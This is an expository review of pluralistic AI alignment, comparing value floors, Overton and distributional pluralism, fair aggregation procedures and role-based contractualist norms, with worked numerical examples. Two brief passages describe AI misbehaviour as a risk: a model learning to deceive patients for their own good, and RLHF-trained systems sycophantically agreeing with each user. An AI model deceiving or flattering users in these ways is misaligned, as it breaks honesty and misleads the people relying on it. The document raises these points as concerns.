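Even with deliberately chosen weights and unlimited data, developers still have to decide what a model should aim at when people disagree. Researchers have proposed aiming at standards that hold regardless of what people choose, at the range of reasonable views, at the outcome of a fair procedure, or at norms agreed for each role a system plays. Some of these aims are compatible with a single reward, but none requires finding a preference that everyone already holds.

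### Standards that hold whatever people choose

Annotators are sometimes wrong, and a reward model fitted to their choices can learn their mistakes. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that people say they want accurate and honest answers but tend to reward answers that agree with them. Representing more people doesn't solve this. The paper argues that a system that encodes every group's usual view of gender roles or outsiders keeps those groups' biases and offers a choice among them.

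They propose a floor that no preference can lower. The model should maximize competence, meaning how well an answer solves the user's actual problem, within three constraints:

$$\max_{y}\;\text{competence}(x,y)\quad\text{subject to } y \text{ being accurate, honest and lawful.}$$

The model may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, however much that would help. If no answer meets every constraint, the model refuses. Honesty has to be a constraint because some lies are useful. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works might persuade more patients to keep taking it, so a model judged only by results could learn to deceive people for their own good.

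A reward fitted to comparisons can't guarantee such a floor, because it gives each violation only a finite penalty. Suppose 98% of annotators reject the invented testimonial when two pitches are otherwise equal, which gives a reward difference of 3.9. If the reward adds up separate qualities, a dishonest pitch that scores 4 points higher on the other qualities still gets the higher total. Developers who want a floor therefore need a separate check that removes unacceptable answers before the reward ranks the rest.

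Within shared limits, Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt to language and local conventions, and to give different advice where people reasonably differ in how they weigh values such as individualism and collectivism. Their position therefore supports shared limits more than a shared reward.

Kazeev and Phan's evidence that popular preferences often fall below the floor is mixed. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe is never justifiable. They also cite the 68% of Europeans who say bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But those respondents are describing how their society works, and they may strongly disapprove of it.

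They also report that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Because these adults are a minority, a single reward fitted to the whole world would probably penalize their view, while a separate reward for a country where most people hold it would not. This makes the example a better argument against local rewards than against a global one.

Critics can reply that the floor is neither neutral nor complete. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each part has a benchmark outside people's preferences: facts for accuracy, results for competence, the model's own beliefs for honesty, and predictable enforcement for lawfulness. They say gender roles have no such benchmark, so by their criterion many views on the subject would count as reasonable differences. Yet they object to a model that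 reproduces a population's misogyny.

Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness doesn't rule it out there. Accuracy requires a model to acknowledge the documented harm, but rejecting the practice also requires a judgment about how children should be treated. How strict the floor is also depends partly on the surrounding society. Kazeev and Phan accept a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute, because users would abandon a stricter assistant.

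### Representing reasonable disagreement

People often disagree without either side being mistaken. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting models to an average preference treats human variation "as noise instead of signal". They argue that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake, and that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation.

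Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three aims for a pluralistic model with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views, so a good answer describes all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
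- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a stated perspective. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population would. Over many conversations, the model supports the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

A single reward can work for Overton pluralism, because people who disagree about the streets may still agree on what a fair summary contains. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring coverage, the share of supported positions that an answer includes, and validity, the share of an answer's positions that people actually support. An answer that includes all three supported positions and one unsupported position has 100% coverage and 75% validity. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to train a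 single small model to give Overton-pluralistic answers using RLHF.

However, ordinary comparisons may not train a reward model to give higher scores to answers that cover the range of reasonable positions. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer assertive answers, and someone who wants more car-free streets might choose an answer that simply agrees. Developers also have to decide which positions are reasonable. If they accept too many, the model will present poorly supported views as equal to well-supported ones.

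A single reward function can also support steerable pluralism if the prompt states the perspective, though it then represents many preferences instead of one. *RMGAP* found that current reward models follow stated preferences only weakly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models as another method for steerable pluralism.

A model that changes its answers to represent a group may still misrepresent it, because the change may follow a stereotype. Suppose 60% of a group supports expansion. A model supports it 50% of the time without instructions, and 90% of the time when a user asks it to answer as a member of that group. The model's answers have moved in the right direction, but its error has grown from 10 percentage points to 30.

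A model may answer accurately while following the wrong priorities. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies organisations with different values, reports that in one domain, models reached similar accuracy although their decision processes matched the organisation's to very different degrees.

Distributional pluralism fits a shared reward least well. Write $P_H(y\mid x)$ for the share of the population that would give answer $y$. From the exact solution of the training objective, the reward that makes the policy match these shares is

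$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{P_H(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

plus any constant for the prompt. So a suitable reward exists whenever the starting model gives some probability to every answer the population gives, but it doesn't measure which answer people prefer. If 70% of people favour $A$ over $B$ but the starting model already writes $A$ 80% of the time, $A$ needs a *lower* reward than $B$, by 0.054 at $\beta=0.1$. Developers would have to change this reward whenever they changed the starting model or the KL penalty.

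A model can also match the total while making large errors for each group. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's invented examples, two equal-sized groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The model's total of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Sorensen and colleagues found early signs that standard training to follow instructions or preferences moves models' survey answers away from the distribution of human answers. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions before and after this training. For LLaMA2-13B and US respondents, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance rose in almost all their comparisons, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

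Even an exact match to a population's distribution of opinions may be undesirable, because it repeats the population's prejudices as often as they occur. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing inequalities can shape this distribution, and that it is unclear whether a model should represent all users, a local community, experts or marginalised groups. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish describing opinion accurately from deciding how to act on it. A model that estimates public opinion should preserve each opinion's share, while a tool for deliberation might give neglected arguments more space.

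Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may rule out some answers and perspectives for reasons such as safety. Those limits can't come from representing the population, so their approach also needs something like a minimum standard for answers.

Preserving disagreement between raters doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, though they describe their findings as preliminary.

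### A fair procedure instead of a discovered preference

People who still disagree may accept a common policy if they had a fair say in choosing it. Conitzer and colleagues propose asking a jury to rank the answers to each prompt, combining the rankings by an openly stated rule, and training the reward model on the combined rankings. This still produces a single reward, but it represents a collective decision rather than a preference that everybody shares.

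They expect this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and to produce more accurate feedback on factual questions. If 101 people are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Conitzer and colleagues also question whether developers can find people's "true" values by correcting their choices for supposed biases. The correction requires a theory of what those values are. It might also remove valuable information, and developers could abuse it to discard inconvenient feedback. This challenges Kazeev and Phan's defense of their floor as what people want on reflection.

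Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad norms, as when majorities have endorsed discrimination. Someone must also decide beforehand who takes part in the procedure and how to combine their judgments, and a vote on those questions would need its own rules.

But setting a floor raises the same difficulty. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor and their reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, so they too rely on a procedure. A fair procedure in turn needs some protections that its participants can't vote away, or a majority could exclude the minority from the next decision.

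### Standards for each role

The approaches above mostly treat people's preferences as something to correct, represent or combine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. An annotator told to pick the less harmful answer is judging the answers against a standard, rather than saying which one they would like to receive. Such choices are evidence about the standard, and preferences in general are only "proxies for our values".

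In one example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers may estimate users' immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out what is owed to the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. For judgments of harm, developers might give more weight to the people most affected, partly because those people often know more about the harm.

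Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align each system with standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while a good assistant should respect its user's values, admit uncertainty and avoid harming others. Developers could still learn a reward from comparisons, but it would measure how well an answer meets the standards for the system's role. On this view, Helpful and Harmless contain evidence about two standards.

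The people affected should negotiate these standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that rules get their authority from an agreement people could reasonably accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people with different interests will agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Agreement also doesn't require any developer to care equally about all of humanity.

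Bell and colleagues provide some evidence that stated reasons and values are useful for writing such standards. Their method uses a language model to turn people's written reasons and general statements about AI into short principles, then groups similar ones and keeps a representative set. Participants preferred the resulting list to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for widespread use. Models trained on the two lists performed about equally well on benchmarks, but the one trained on reasons and values emphasized ethics and safety more. The participants' verdict is itself a preference, so it is better evidence that people would accept the principles than that the principles are right.

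Negotiation may fail or reach an unfair result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people *would* agree on, but then somebody has to predict the agreement, and the prediction may favour whoever makes it. Kazeev and Phan object that people who accept corruption or discrimination could write it into the agreement. Contractualists can answer that the victims are also parties and could reasonably reject such terms, though in practice this protects them only if they have a real say in the agreement.

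### Shared values and agreement in choices

These disputes involve the questions of whether some values are correct for everyone and whether people's recorded choices agree. Answering one doesn't answer the other. In the table, an "outside check" is a way to test an answer without asking what people prefer.

| | Choices mostly agree | Choices divide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Who is president of South Africa? | Are vaccines safe? |
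| No outside check | Which date format suits readers in one country? | Should family duty come before a career? |

People can agree on something false. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which the typical respondent in a rich country underestimates the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. If 90% of annotators chose an answer with the lower figure, a reward model could predict their choices with no calibration error and still score the false answer higher. People can also agree on a date format that isn't correct for everyone.

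Disagreement doesn't settle whether a question has a right answer either. Some people deny that vaccines are safe, but vaccine safety is still a question of fact. Nor does the lack of an independent way to check an answer prove that there is no right one. Many philosophers hold that slavery is wrong whatever anyone believes, although no measurement could confirm it.

Sorensen and colleagues blur this distinction by defining a correct answer as one that people can conclusively verify or that an overwhelming majority accepts. Under the second criterion, a misconception would be correct if enough people accepted it.

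Kazeev and Phan separate the questions more carefully. They defend their floor as an objectivity of means, not ends, because accurate information and predictable rules help people pursue almost any goal. This argument could hold even if people's goals had nothing in common, so it doesn't show that people share a reward.

Even if objective values exist, pooled training may not find them, because annotators may misjudge or ignore them. Pooling may also succeed if there are no objective values, since people may still make similar choices. Agreement makes a shared reward easier to learn, but it doesn't show that a model should follow that reward.

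### One answer for everyone, or different systems

Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice between one shared AI system and several to a group deciding where to eat. If people disagree strongly, they can split up and go to different restaurants. Different countries or communities could likewise have different AI systems. But a national government may need one system for decisions that affect all its citizens, and self-driving cars on the same road need compatible rules.

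Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest considering how much a system affects people other than its user. If it hardly affects them, disagreement matters little, because each person can have a system suited to their own goals. Someone who likes brief answers loses nothing when a neighbour gets detailed ones. If one person's system can harm others, for example by helping to commit fraud, the people involved need common rules even if the user objects.

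A common policy gives some people answers they don't want, and they may be the same minority each time. It also gives power to whoever chooses the procedure and weights for combining preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts that methods for combining feedback could preserve disagreement, but argues that the commercial demand for scale, consistency and usability favours a single pattern of responses. Developers may therefore give everybody the same answer even where they don't need to.

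*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and claims, citing other work, that no single system can be aligned fairly with several stakeholders. It describes letting stakeholders set their own targets instead, but that can't resolve cases where one decision binds everyone. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, or come into conflict because they pursue different goals.

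Systems that adapt to each user may also just agree with them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that RLHF can produce this sycophancy, which removes the variety of views from individual conversations. Each user could then hear only their own opinions, even if the model expresses many different ones across the population.

Developers can combine different rewards with common limits, which requires agreement on what a system must not do but not on a complete ranking of answers. For example, an assistant could help one user argue for more car-free streets and another argue against them, while refusing to invent accident figures for either. Kazeev and Phan, Sorensen and colleagues, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues all allow some version of this, though they disagree about where the limits should come from.

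Offering different perspectives helps only people who can find and use them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend studying whether users can find other views, steer a system predictably, and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. Comparing a model's answers with survey results can't test any of these abilities.
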